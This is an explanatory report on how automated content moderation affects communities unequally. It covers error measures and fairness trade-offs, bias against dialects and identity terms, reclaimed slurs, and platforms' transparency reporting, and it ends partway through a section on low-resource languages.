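# Unequal effects of automated content moderation on communities, and how to assess them before a policy is adopted

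## How automated moderation decides what to remove

Content moderation means deciding which posts may stay on an online platform, how widely the platform shows them and which accounts may keep posting. Large platforms rely on software for much of this work because of the volume. TikTok users published more than 42.2 billion videos between April and June 2026, and the company removed about 188.3 million of them, or 0.4%, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). At that scale, even a very accurate system makes many mistakes, and they affect some communities more than others. Software may remove posts that the rules, correctly applied, permit (over-removal), and do so more often for one community than for another. It may also miss abuse or falsehoods that harm a particular group (under-protection).

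Automated moderation is older than modern AI. The digital-rights group EFF recounted in 2026 that platforms had long used spam filters, lists of banned words and hash-matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an upload with those of known illegal images. According to *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025), systems that learn from examples came into use around 2016. Reliance on them grew quickly in 2020, when the pandemic cut the number of human reviewers while social media use and misinformation rose. EFF argued at the time that the expansion should be temporary, but it now describes automation as a permanent feature of moderation.

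### From written rule to appeal

Suppose a woman posts a slur that a stranger shouted at her, in order to condemn it. Whether her post stays up depends first on a written rule. Meta's rule on hateful conduct bans slurs but lets people repeat them to condemn or report on someone else's speech, and lets people use them to refer to themselves or in an empowering way. The exception applies only where the speaker's intention is clear; otherwise Meta "may remove content". Correctly applied, the rule permits the woman's post. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) traces how the rule grew from about 50 words in 2011 to 1,600 at the end of 2024, before Meta loosened it in 2025 and cut it to roughly 1,300.

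In the conventional process, policy staff turn the rule into instructions for annotators, who mark sample posts as violating or permitted. Engineers use those labelled posts to train a classifier, a program that scores each post for how likely it is to break a rule. The classifier learns which combinations of words, images and other signals tended to go with a "violating" label, rather than learning from the written rule, so how well it handles the exception for condemnation depends on the examples used to train it.

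When the woman publishes, the classifier might score her post at 0.86. The platform removes the post if its threshold, the score above which it acts, is 0.8, but leaves it up if the threshold is 0.9. A platform can also set two thresholds, removing posts above the higher one automatically and sending those in between to a human reviewer. User flags can also send posts to these reviewers. *SoK* (Singhal, Ling and colleagues, 2022) describes how some platforms pass flagged posts to moderators, while others delete a post once enough users have flagged it.

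If the platform removes the post, the woman can appeal. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, gives users in the EU that right. Over two years, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Independent dispute bodies reviewed over 1,800 cases from Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed. Both figures cover only contested decisions, so neither is an error rate for moderation as a whole. People presumably contest the decisions they think are wrong, and a community whose members rarely appeal will have few reversals however many mistakes platforms make in moderating its posts.

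### Classifiers and language models when the rule changes

A platform can also use a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can follow written instructions. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes putting the policy itself into the prompt, the text that the model receives. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the prompt combines an instruction, the policy and the content, and the model returns a probability that the content violates the policy. The platform then applies a threshold to that probability, as it would to a classifier's score. The paper's example prompt also includes the account's name, biography and stated country, so the model's output may depend on who is posting as well as what the post contains.

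The difference could matter for the woman's post because a language model is given the exception for condemnation. Keydar and colleagues expect such models to identify some slurs as reclaimed or reported where keyword filters would remove them.

The two systems also differ in how quickly they adopt a rule change. A classifier keeps applying the old rule until staff have gathered and labelled new examples and retrained it, which typically takes weeks according to *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026). With a language model, staff edit the prompt and the new text applies to the next post. However, *Case as Judge* (2026) notes that even minor changes in a policy's wording or presentation can alter decisions on unchanged content, so an edit to one clause may also change removals that staff did not mean to affect.

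The model may also fail to follow the new text. *Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026) tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on 500 medical claims and 500 posts from a hate-speech dataset. Each model first decided whether to remove or allow each item without a policy. It then received a policy looser or stricter than its defaults, and the researchers counted how often its decisions changed. When told to apply a stricter medical policy, Llama reversed only 10.2% of its decisions to allow a claim. When told to be more permissive about hate speech, Llama reversed 50.9% of its removals and Mistral reversed 73.4%.

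These rates probably exaggerate the resistance. The count appears to include every item that a model had first allowed, or first removed, even where the new policy would agree with the old decision, as when a stricter policy should still allow a true medical claim. The models are also far smaller than the leading ones of 2026. Still, further training on examples of the new policy did not reliably help. It raised Llama's figure for the strict medical policy to 45.2% and lowered Mistral's in all four conditions. A platform that wants to know whom a new rule will affect therefore has to examine the decisions its system makes under that rule, not just the rule's wording.

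### Counting the mistakes

Four measures, defined here through an example, describe how well such a system works. Suppose users publish 1,000,000 posts, of which 10,000 break a rule and 990,000 do not. The base rate, the share of posts that actually break the rule, is 1%.

The system catches 90% of the violating posts. This is its recall, and it yields 9,000 correct removals and 1,000 misses. It also acts on 1% of the permitted posts, which is its false positive rate, and so wrongly removes 9,900. Precision is the share of posts acted on that really broke the rule: 9,000 out of 18,900, or about 48%. More than half of the removals are mistakes, although the system judges 99% of permitted posts correctly. The permitted posts are so numerous that 1% of them outweighs 90% of the violating ones. With b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate:

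precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Raising the threshold makes the system act on fewer posts of both kinds, so wrong removals fall and misses rise. The middle row of the table below is the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates for the same million posts.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Right removals | Wrong removals | Missed violations | Precision |
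|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 97% | 3% | 9,700 | 29,700 | 300 | 25% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 1,000 | 48% |
| Higher | 70% | 0.2% | 7,000 | 1,980 | 3,000 | 78% |

No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, but a better classifier can reduce both. Which row a platform should prefer depends on how harmful it considers each kind of error.

Precision also falls when violations are rarer. At a base rate of 0.1%, the middle row's recall and false positive rate would produce 900 correct removals and 9,990 wrong ones, so precision would be about 8%. Real rates can be that low. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence on Facebook of adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07% to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and of violent and graphic content at 0.20% to 0.21%. Prevalence is a share of views, not of posts, so it only approximates a base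 rate.

Meta nonetheless reports a precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which implies a false positive rate well under the example's 1%. In the third quarter of 2025, mistaken removals made up less than 0.1% of the content users produced but about 10% of the content Meta removed, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates precision by having people relabel samples of the content it acted on, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to break ties. Reviewers therefore check decisions against Meta's own reading of its rules. If reviewers and software misread a dialect in the same way, the mistake counts as a correct removal.

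Averages can also mislead. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains why the company calculates wrong removals separately for each type of harm. It acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam a quarter and on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement, so a single precision figure would mostly describe spam. Likewise, a platform could have 91% precision overall but much lower precision for a small group whose posts barely affect the average.

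Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is even less useful. The system in the example is 98.9% accurate, but a program that removed nothing would be 99% accurate. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found high accuracy alongside much lower recall in reports that platforms filed under the Digital Services Act for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00 and a recall of 0.52, while YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.99 and a recall of 0.0015 for users' content. YouTube's recall figure would mean that its systems miss almost everything they should catch, but an unusual way of counting seems a more likely explanation.

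### How far platforms rely on automation in 2026

TikTok publishes some of the clearest figures on automated moderation. In the second quarter of 2026, automated systems detected 97.4% of the violations behind its removals worldwide, and the company took down 99.5% of the videos before any user reported them. It reinstated about 6.3 million videos after appeals. A person may still decide whether to remove a post that software has found, but this is now unusual on TikTok in the European Union. Of roughly 104 million removals there in the first half of 2026, 94.1% happened without human review (Social Media Today, 2026). TikTok had 3,738 moderators covering the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

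According to *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta is moving enforcement to newer AI models in 2026 but keeping people in charge of writing policy, training and testing the models, and making the final decision when someone appeals the loss of an account.

Comparisons across companies are much less reliable. Platforms must send a record of each moderation decision to the European Commission's public database. Trujillo and colleagues examined the 630 million records that eight large platforms filed for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its records as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its records as manual, even though it dated almost every decision to the day the content appeared, which the researchers call implausible. Facebook and Instagram classed no decisions as fully automated in the database but described extensive automation in their separate reports.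 The law also requires platforms to break down the performance of their automated systems by official EU language, which is one of the few public sources of information on how enforcement differs between groups of speakers. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, and X covered seven.

Automation is also better suited to some rules than to others. The Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* records a discussion in which participants thought AI tools were relatively good at judging content that can be identified from the post alone, such as nudity. They found the tools far less effective on misinformation, which has to be checked against information outside the post.

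### Actions other than removing a post

Removal is one of several actions a platform can take once a score passes the threshold. Singhal and colleagues distinguish hard moderation, which takes content or accounts off the platform, from soft moderation, which leaves them up with a warning or a smaller audience. Suspending an account has a wider effect than removing a post because it cuts the person off from followers and prevents future posts that would have broken no rule.

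A soft measure is an action short of removal. A label or note leaves the post up but warns readers to doubt it. Demotion, or reduced distribution, shows the post to fewer people, and its author may never find out. Reddit has quarantined whole communities behind a warning page that visitors must click through. Strikes are harder to classify. Two or three can lock a user out for 12 hours, but Singhal and colleagues still count this as soft because the ban is not permanent.

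Platforms can also take away income. TikTok may suspend a creator's ability to earn from live broadcasts if the creator's behavior doesn't change after a warning. This penalty most affects people who make their living from their posts.

Each of these actions can affect some communities more than others, and most of them don't appear in a count of removals. If a platform starts demoting a certain kind of post instead of deleting it, the gap between two communities' removal rates may close even though one community's posts still reach far fewer readers.

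## What makes an effect disproportionate

Suppose a platform removes the posts of a religious minority at twice the rate of everyone else's. The minority's members may break the rules more often, the classifier may misread them, or the platform may have banned something that only they do. People call all of these effects disproportionate, but they need different remedies. At least five claims are worth keeping apart:

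- The platform removes the group's posts more often. The removal ratio, one group's rate of removal divided by another's, measures this.
- The platform wrongly removes more of what the group is entitled to post. Its false positive rate is higher than other groups'.
- When the platform removes one of the group's posts, it is more often mistaken. Its precision for the group is lower.
- The rule itself names the group, or bans something that mainly its members do.
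- The platform protects the group less, because it misses more of the abuse or falsehoods that harm it.

These claims require different evidence. Anyone who knows which group each post came from can calculate a removal ratio. Estimating precision also requires judging a sample of removed posts, and estimating a false positive rate requires judging posts that the platform left up. Measuring how well moderation protects a group requires a sample of posts that attack or mislead the group, whoever wrote them.

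Error rates cannot reveal a biased rule, because if a rule bans a community's ordinary speech, removing that speech counts as a correct decision. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), describing methods used at Facebook in *Fairness On The Ground*, therefore separate the fairness of a policy from the fairness of its implementation, meaning how evenly people and software apply it. If they find no gap in implementation but the concern persists, they examine the policy or the design of the product itself.

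A group can also suffer from too much moderation and too little at once. In *Disparate Content Moderation*, Appelman (2023) distinguishes harm a platform does to users, such as unjustified removal, from harm between users that it fails to stop, such as harassment. Her interviews covered about ten organizations, among them groups working for sex workers, transgender people and access to abortion. The interviews included no Muslim, migrant or anti-racist organization, so they show what kinds of harm people report rather than how common each is.

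### Who bears the burden

An automated decision about a post affects more people than one about a loan, which helps or harms the borrower being screened. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2022), in *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems*, identify four affected groups: the people who write posts, the people the posts are about, the people who read them, and the people who report them or supply evidence about them. Their paper is about detecting misinformation, but the same groups are affected when software detects abuse.

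A post might accuse a minority's shopkeepers of selling tainted food. If the accusation is true and the platform removes it, the person who posted it loses an equal chance to take part in public discussion, and readers lose a warning they were entitled to see. If the accusation is false and the platform leaves it up, readers get worse information and the shopkeepers' reputation suffers. The harm can be much more severe, as with the WhatsApp rumors cited by Neumann and colleagues, which led a mob in India to murder the people named in them.

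The shopkeepers' neighbors might report the post. If the platform gives their word less credit than it deserves, they are also treated unjustly. For example, a platform that checks only the claims most users ask about will ignore reports from a small community. Members of a group that receives a lot of abuse may also have to do more of the reporting, which means reading the abuse.

One decision can help a community in one role and hurt it in another. Facebook reportedly loosened its misinformation standards for some conservative sources after complaints of bias. According to Neumann and colleagues' analysis, this left conservative readers more exposed to falsehoods. A decision can also affect the same person in two roles. When a platform wrongly removes a gay user's post about being gay, it silences him as the author and treats the identity he describes as offensive.

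### Two groups under the same classifier

A system that makes errors at the same rates for everyone can still produce very unequal results. Suppose two groups each publish 100,000 posts, and the classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% for both. The only difference is that 1% of Group A's posts break the rule, compared with 4% of Group B's.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
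| Posts that break the rule | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Right removals | 900 | 3,600 |
| Wrong removals | 990 | 960 |
| All removals | 1,890 | 4,560 |
| Missed violations | 100 | 400 |
| Precision | 48% | 79% |

The platform removes Group B's posts 2.4 times as often as Group A's. Yet more than half of Group A's removals are mistakes, compared with about a fifth of Group B's. Advocates for either group could therefore cite an accurate figure to argue that their group is worse off. If people mostly abuse members of their own group, Group B's members also face four times as much abuse that the system has missed as Group A's members do.

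Inferring the cause of a removal ratio is harder still, because different causes can produce similar ratios. If two groups both resemble Group A, each loses 1,890 posts. If the classifier's false positive rate for one of them doubles to 2%, that group loses 2,880 posts, and the removal ratio is about 1.5. If the classifier's error rates instead stay the same and the group's base rate rises from 1% to 2.1%, it loses 2,869 posts, and the ratio is again about 1.5.

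The platform makes 1,980 wrong removals if the classifier has got worse for the group, and 979 if the group breaks the rule more often. Nobody could tell these two situations apart from removal counts, but a check of the removed posts would show whether precision had fallen from 48% to 31%, as in the first situation, or risen to 66%, as in the second.

A fixed cut-off for the ratio does not solve the problem. One such cut-off is the four-fifths rule in US employment practice, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as a warning sign. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* argues that it is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that it catches some harmless practices and misses some harmful ones. In moderation, the result also depends on whether one compares the posts kept or the posts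 removed. Group B keeps 95.4% of its posts and Group A keeps 98.1%, a ratio of 0.97, which easily passes the four-fifths test. Under the same decisions, Group B's posts are removed at 2.4 times the rate of Group A's.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

When base rates differ between groups, a classifier that sometimes removes permitted posts cannot have equal recall, equal false positive rates and equal precision for every group all at once. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows why with simple algebra.

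Take the earlier formula for precision, in which b is a group's base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Writing q for precision and solving for f gives:

f = r × b / (1 − b) × (1 − q) / q

If two groups have the same r and the same q, the only term on the right that can differ is b / (1 − b), the odds that a post breaks the rule. Different base rates therefore produce different false positive rates. The only exception that matters in practice is a system that never removes a permitted post, so that f is zero and q is one for both groups.

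In the example, the odds are 1 to 99 for Group A and 1 to 24 for Group B, about 4.1 times as high. Making precision equal while keeping recall at 90% would therefore require a false positive rate 4.1 times as high for Group B. The platform could improve the classifier for Group A until that group's false positive rate fell to 0.24%, or let Group B's rate rise to 4.1%, which would add 3,000 wrong removals. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) makes the general point that equal recall and equal precision are compatible, but only with unequal false positive rates.

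*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a parallel result for scores before anyone applies a threshold. It considers three conditions. The scores must be calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the posts scored at 0.3 in each group break the rule. The average score of rule-breaking posts must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of permitted posts.

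Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, b. If permitted posts average x and rule-breaking posts average y, then (1 − b) × x + b × y = b, which rearranges to b / (1 − b) = x / (1 − y). Two groups with the same x and y must therefore have the same base rate, unless prediction is perfect, with every permitted post scoring 0 and every rule-breaking post scoring 1. In the approximate version of the theorem, a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the base rates are almost equal. The theorem applies to human moderators as much as to software.

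Chouldechova's formula also shows how large a gap in false positive rates results from different base rates. If 1% of one group's posts and 1.1% of another's break the rule, equal recall and equal precision require false positive rates that differ by a factor of only 1.1. Base rates alone would not explain a false positive rate four times as high for one of those groups.

### The case for each standard

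The modern argument over these standards began with COMPAS, a tool that many US jurisdictions use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that, among people who did not reoffend, the tool rated black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both claims could be true because the groups reoffended at different rates: 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the Florida data that ProPublica used.

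Equal removal rates are the simplest standard. They require no judgment about which posts broke the rule, which is an advantage if one distrusts the people making that judgment. But Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that even a system that made no mistakes would fail this test whenever groups broke the rule at different rates. To bring Group A's removals up to Group B's total, the platform would have to remove 2,670 more of Group A's posts, of which at most 100 could be violations. US law on disparate impact, which covers fields such as employment and housing, does not require equal outcomes. In a 1971 case, the Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose diploma requirement kept black workers from promotion because the diploma had little to do with the job, but the same gap would have been lawful if the job had needed it.

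The argument for equal error rates starts with the users who followed the rules. If two users both posted something permitted, it seems unfair that one ran a greater risk of losing the post because of the community she belongs to. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) adds that precision concerns what a platform should believe about a post, whereas fairness usually concerns what it should do. Hellman's preferred measure is the ratio of the false positive rate to the rate of missed violations. In her view, a difference in that ratio between groups suggests that something is wrong but does not by itself make the system unfair.

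*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) objects that error rates depend heavily on cases far from the threshold. Suppose Group A's members post another 99,000 items, all holiday photographs that no classifier would remove. Their false positive rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, although the platform still wrongly removes the same 990 posts. A low rate may therefore mean only that a community posts a lot of harmless material.

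Equalizing error rates can also hurt people without helping anyone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. Under the same threshold, the first group has a higher false positive rate. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its rate to match the first group's 26.9%, which means wrongly acting on more of the second group's members.

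Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing for every group. If posts scored at 0.8 broke the rule 80% of the time in one group and 50% in another, a reviewer who knew this would have reason to treat identical scores differently. But calibration is a weak safeguard. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by neighborhood and ignores their income and credit history. The scores can be calibrated for both black and white applicants while the bank still rejects creditworthy black applicants who live in poorer areas. A moderation system that gave every post in a dialect the same average score would have the same flaw. Calibration also does not guarantee equal precision, because one group's removed posts may score further above the threshold than another's.

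### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer a different standard, in which the decision-maker estimates as accurately as possible how likely each case is to be a violation and applies one threshold to all cases. The relative harm of the two errors determines the threshold. Suppose a missed violation does one unit of harm and a wrong removal does four. If a post has probability p of breaking the rule, leaving it up has an expected harm of p, and removing it has an expected harm of 4 × (1 − p). Removal has the lower expected harm when p is above 0.8, whoever wrote the post.

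On this view, fairness requires one rule for all, and unequal error rates are a by-product of different base rates. Equalizing the error rates would mean holding people to different standards. In the Florida data, a shared threshold gives black defendants a higher false positive rate than white defendants, so equalizing the rates would require a higher threshold for black defendants and a lower one for white defendants. White defendants would then face detention at a lower level of risk, and if most violence is between members of the same community, black communities would be less protected from it.

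Bakalar and colleagues use a test that meets this standard. They look at posts scored right at the threshold and compare the share in each group that broke the rule. If 80% of Group B's borderline posts broke the rule but only 60% of Group A's did, the platform would be removing Group A's posts on weaker evidence. Unlike a false positive rate, this share does not change when a group posts more clearly harmless content, such as holiday photographs.

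Hedden offers the clearest argument that error rates can differ between groups without unfairness. In his example, people receive coins labeled with their true chance of landing heads and are randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A predictor reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. In the first room, 12 people hold coins marked 0.75 and 8 hold coins marked 0.125. In the second, 10 hold coins marked 0.6 and 10 hold coins marked 0.4. If the coins land exactly in proportion to their odds, each room has ten heads. The false positive rates are then 30% in the first room and 40% in the second, the false negative rates are 10% and 40%, and precision is 75% and 60%, although nobody was treated differently because of their room. Of the eleven statistical standards Hedden examines, calibration is the only one the example does not rule out as a requirement of fairness, though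 he allows that violating the others may be evidence of unfairness.

In a reply published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, critics argue that the coin example does not carry over to most automated systems in use, where the other standards remain relevant and may even be necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports a further objection by the philosopher Lily Hu that a score calibrated for men and women, or for black and white people, will still mean different things for other groups unless it is perfectly accurate.

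Hedden's example shows that unequal error rates don't prove unfairness, but it gives no reason to trust a platform's scores as much as the labels on the coins. Those labels are correct by definition, while a moderation classifier's scores may be wrong, and may be consistently too high or too low for a particular dialect.

Applying a single threshold also treats mistakes as equally harmful to everyone. The philosopher Robert Long, whose argument the Encyclopedia summarizes, holds that if errors harm one group more, the threshold for acting against its members should differ. That could apply to a community with few other places to speak. The Encyclopedia also reports a test proposed by Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, under which a system is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve that accuracy without unreasonably worsening it for others.

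The right standard may also depend on what the platform does with the score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal rates of missed cases may matter most when a positive result only triggers a second look, while equal false positive rates may matter most when it leads directly to detention. By the same reasoning, recall should get more weight when a score sends a post to a human reviewer, and false positives should get more weight when software removes the post outright.

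### A slur used by the people it targets

Reclaimed slurs are hard to judge by any of these standards, because the same words can be an insult from one speaker and an expression of belonging from another. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) asked annotators to judge posts containing LGBTQ slurs. They judged 15.5% of the uses harmful if the author belonged to the group the slur refers to, and 82.4% if the author did not. The language models in the study overwhelmingly flagged reclaimed uses as harmful. In *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, two older toxicity classifiers also gave their highest scores to examples with reclaimed slurs.

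In a hypothetical set of 10,000 posts containing such a slur, members of the group wrote 1,000 and outsiders wrote 9,000. If the rule prohibits posts that the annotators would judge harmful, about 76% of the posts break it. A classifier that uses only the word would score every post at 0.76, and a platform with a threshold of 0.7 would remove them all.

Among these posts, the removal rate, recall and false positive rate are all 100% for both groups, and every author faced the same threshold. Yet 84.5% of the members' removals are mistakes (845 of 1,000), compared with 17.6% of the outsiders' (1,584 of 9,000). Of the measures considered here, only precision and calibration detect this disparity.

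The results change if the assessment counts everything the two groups post. Suppose members publish 100,000 posts in all and outsiders 9.9 million, and the platform rightly leaves the rest up. The removal ratio is then 11, and the members' false positive rate is about 50 times the outsiders'. An assessment of the same decisions can therefore find no gap or a very large one, depending on which posts it includes.

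Suppose the platform now takes account of who is speaking. Members' posts score 0.155 and stay up, while outsiders' posts score 0.824 and are removed. The scores are calibrated for both groups and the same threshold still applies to everyone, but the error rates are as far apart as they can be. The platform leaves up all 155 harmful posts by members, so it does not protect the people they attack. It also removes all 1,584 permitted posts by outsiders, including those that quote the slur to condemn it.

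Hedden notes that a ban on using group membership, which some people think fairness requires, can conflict with calibration, and in that case he would give up the ban. Corbett-Davies and Goel take a similar view, citing evidence that women reoffend less often than men with the same COMPAS score, so a tool that ignores sex overstates women's risk of reoffending. Using group membership can also be impractical for platforms. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (2019) describes a commercial system whose engineers could not reliably observe group membership when the system made its decision, so they could not set a separate threshold for each group. Inferring group membership can itself do harm, as Neumann and colleagues warn about software that infers the gender of transgender people.

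A system that could recognize how a speaker was using a slur would depend much less on the speaker's identity. Annotators in the 2024 study tended to judge members' posts harmful when the speaker was slurring someone else, and accepted outsiders' posts when the speaker was clearly condemning the slur. A classifier that detected those differences could reduce wrong removals and missed attacks for both groups. Hellman, too, considers greater accuracy the most promising way to make such systems fairer.

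All of these calculations assume that the annotators' judgments are correct, and Bakalar and colleagues warn against assuming this about labels in general. If a platform's reviewers ignored the exception for reclaimed slurs, measured precision would be 100% for both groups, even though the members had lost the same posts.

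## Why classifiers wrongly flag some communities' speech

A classifier can learn unintended associations from its labeled examples. Researchers have studied four causes of wrong flags in particular: identity words may appear mostly in abusive examples, annotators may misread a dialect, a language may have few labeled examples, and a slur may mean opposite things depending on the speaker, about whom the software has no information.

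### Words that name a group

Early classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds moderation tools, gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score, though no ordinary hate-speech rule prohibits it. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the error to the training data, which consisted of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Annotators had marked a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave the discussion. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in a test sample were toxic, which implies that nearly 60% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. The classifier had so few ordinary uses of the word to learn from that it treated the word itself as evidence of abuse.

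Newer data has the same imbalance. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues audited five commercial moderation services with more than five million English-language queries between March and August 2024. In HateXplain, one of the four labeled datasets they used, 85% of the sentences that used a neutral word for a marginalized group were labeled as hate speech.

To isolate the effect of such words, the researchers replaced a term for a majority group with one for a minority group and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. Most minority terms raised the score, and LGBTQ terms did so in every service and dataset. "Gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to move a sentence from 0.6 to 0.84, past a threshold of 0.8. Terms for Latino people usually scored slightly lower than "white". OpenAI's service showed the least bias in this test.

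The services' overall error rates varied greatly across datasets. Texts in Civil Comments average 48 words, while HateXplain contains short posts.

| Service | Civil Comments: permitted texts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful texts missed | HateXplain: permitted texts flagged | HateXplain: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
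| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Perspective (Jigsaw) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

Perspective's false positive rate on Civil Comments may be low partly because Jigsaw, which developed Perspective, also published that dataset. In ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset of subtle hate, Google's service flagged 385 of the 400 sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Neither dataset resembles a platform's ordinary traffic, so these rates describe performance on difficult material.

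Two of the researchers also read 928 texts that the services had wrongly flagged, according to the datasets' labels. Neutral statements containing an identity word made up 27% of Microsoft's wrong flags and 6% of Perspective's. But the researchers judged that 13% of Perspective's supposed errors and 10% of OpenAI's were hateful texts, so some of the measured false positives were labeling mistakes.

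### A dialect that annotators misread

In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) reported in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that the toxicity classifier Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second a score of 6%. Perspective was trained on ratings by annotators who knew nothing about the writer of each text.

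Sap and colleagues examined two widely used datasets of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets. Twitter accounts don't usually state a user's race, so the researchers used dialect as a proxy. A statistical model estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English. The higher that likelihood, the more often annotators had labeled the tweet "offensive" in the first dataset (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35).

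Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. The first wrongly classified 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in what the researchers call white-aligned English. The second wrongly classified 26.0% of the non-abusive tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% of the white-aligned ones. It also classified as normal 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had labeled abusive, hateful or spam, but only 4.2% of such tweets in African American English.

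The first classifier was nonetheless more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). It could combine that accuracy on African American English with a false positive rate of 46.3% only if annotators had labeled at least 87% of the African American English tweets in the test offensive. A classifier could then be right most of the time by flagging nearly all of them. If annotators had misread many of those tweets as offensive, the true false positive rate was higher than 46.3%.

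The way researchers collected the tweets contributed to this. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) note in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* that the smaller dataset began with a search for terms from a hate-speech lexicon. Some of those terms are common in African American English, so the search gathered a disproportionate number of tweets in that dialect.

Davidson and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, then ran the classifiers on 1.1 million tweets by users whose language was typical of Black Americans ("Black-aligned" tweets) and 14.5 million by users whose language was typical of white Americans ("white-aligned" tweets). The datasets had eleven undesirable categories in total, such as hate speech, harassment and sexism. The classifiers put Black-aligned tweets in nine of these significantly more often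 than white-aligned ones. The largest gap was for "offensive" language, at 17.3% of Black-aligned tweets and 6.5% of white-aligned ones. The two exceptions were racism categories. One classifier labeled 0.1% of Black-aligned and 0.3% of white-aligned tweets as racism, and another labeled about 0.1% of each, with no significant difference.

Nobody had labeled these tweets for abuse, so the ratios could reflect classifier errors, real differences in how often each group's tweets were abusive, or both. As a partial check, the researchers compared only tweets containing the same keyword. Among tweets with the b-word, the classifier trained on the largest dataset labeled 7.4% of Black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of white-aligned ones as hate speech. Among tweets with the n-word, which was fifteen times as common in Black-aligned tweets, the gap on hate speech sometimes reversed. Another classifier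 gave that label to 57.8% of Black-aligned tweets and 64.5% of white-aligned ones. Differences in vocabulary therefore explain only part of the disparity.

More recent evidence on dialect is more limited. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used open model, gave African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times as high as standard American English. Its score for "identity hate" was 8.8 times as high. The readers in Hartmann and colleagues' study attributed between 1% and 7% of each commercial service's wrong flags to dialect. These tests do not cover the strongest language models of 2026, which may understand the dialect much better.

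### Languages with little training data

One post collected for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) mixes Swahili and English. The writer jokes that "ugly" people like him, whom he refers to with the n-word, keep no mirror in the mansion and believe they look like God. The part about the mirror is in Swahili, so a classifier trained on little Swahili would miss it and might recognize little in that half of the sentence besides "ugly" and the slur.

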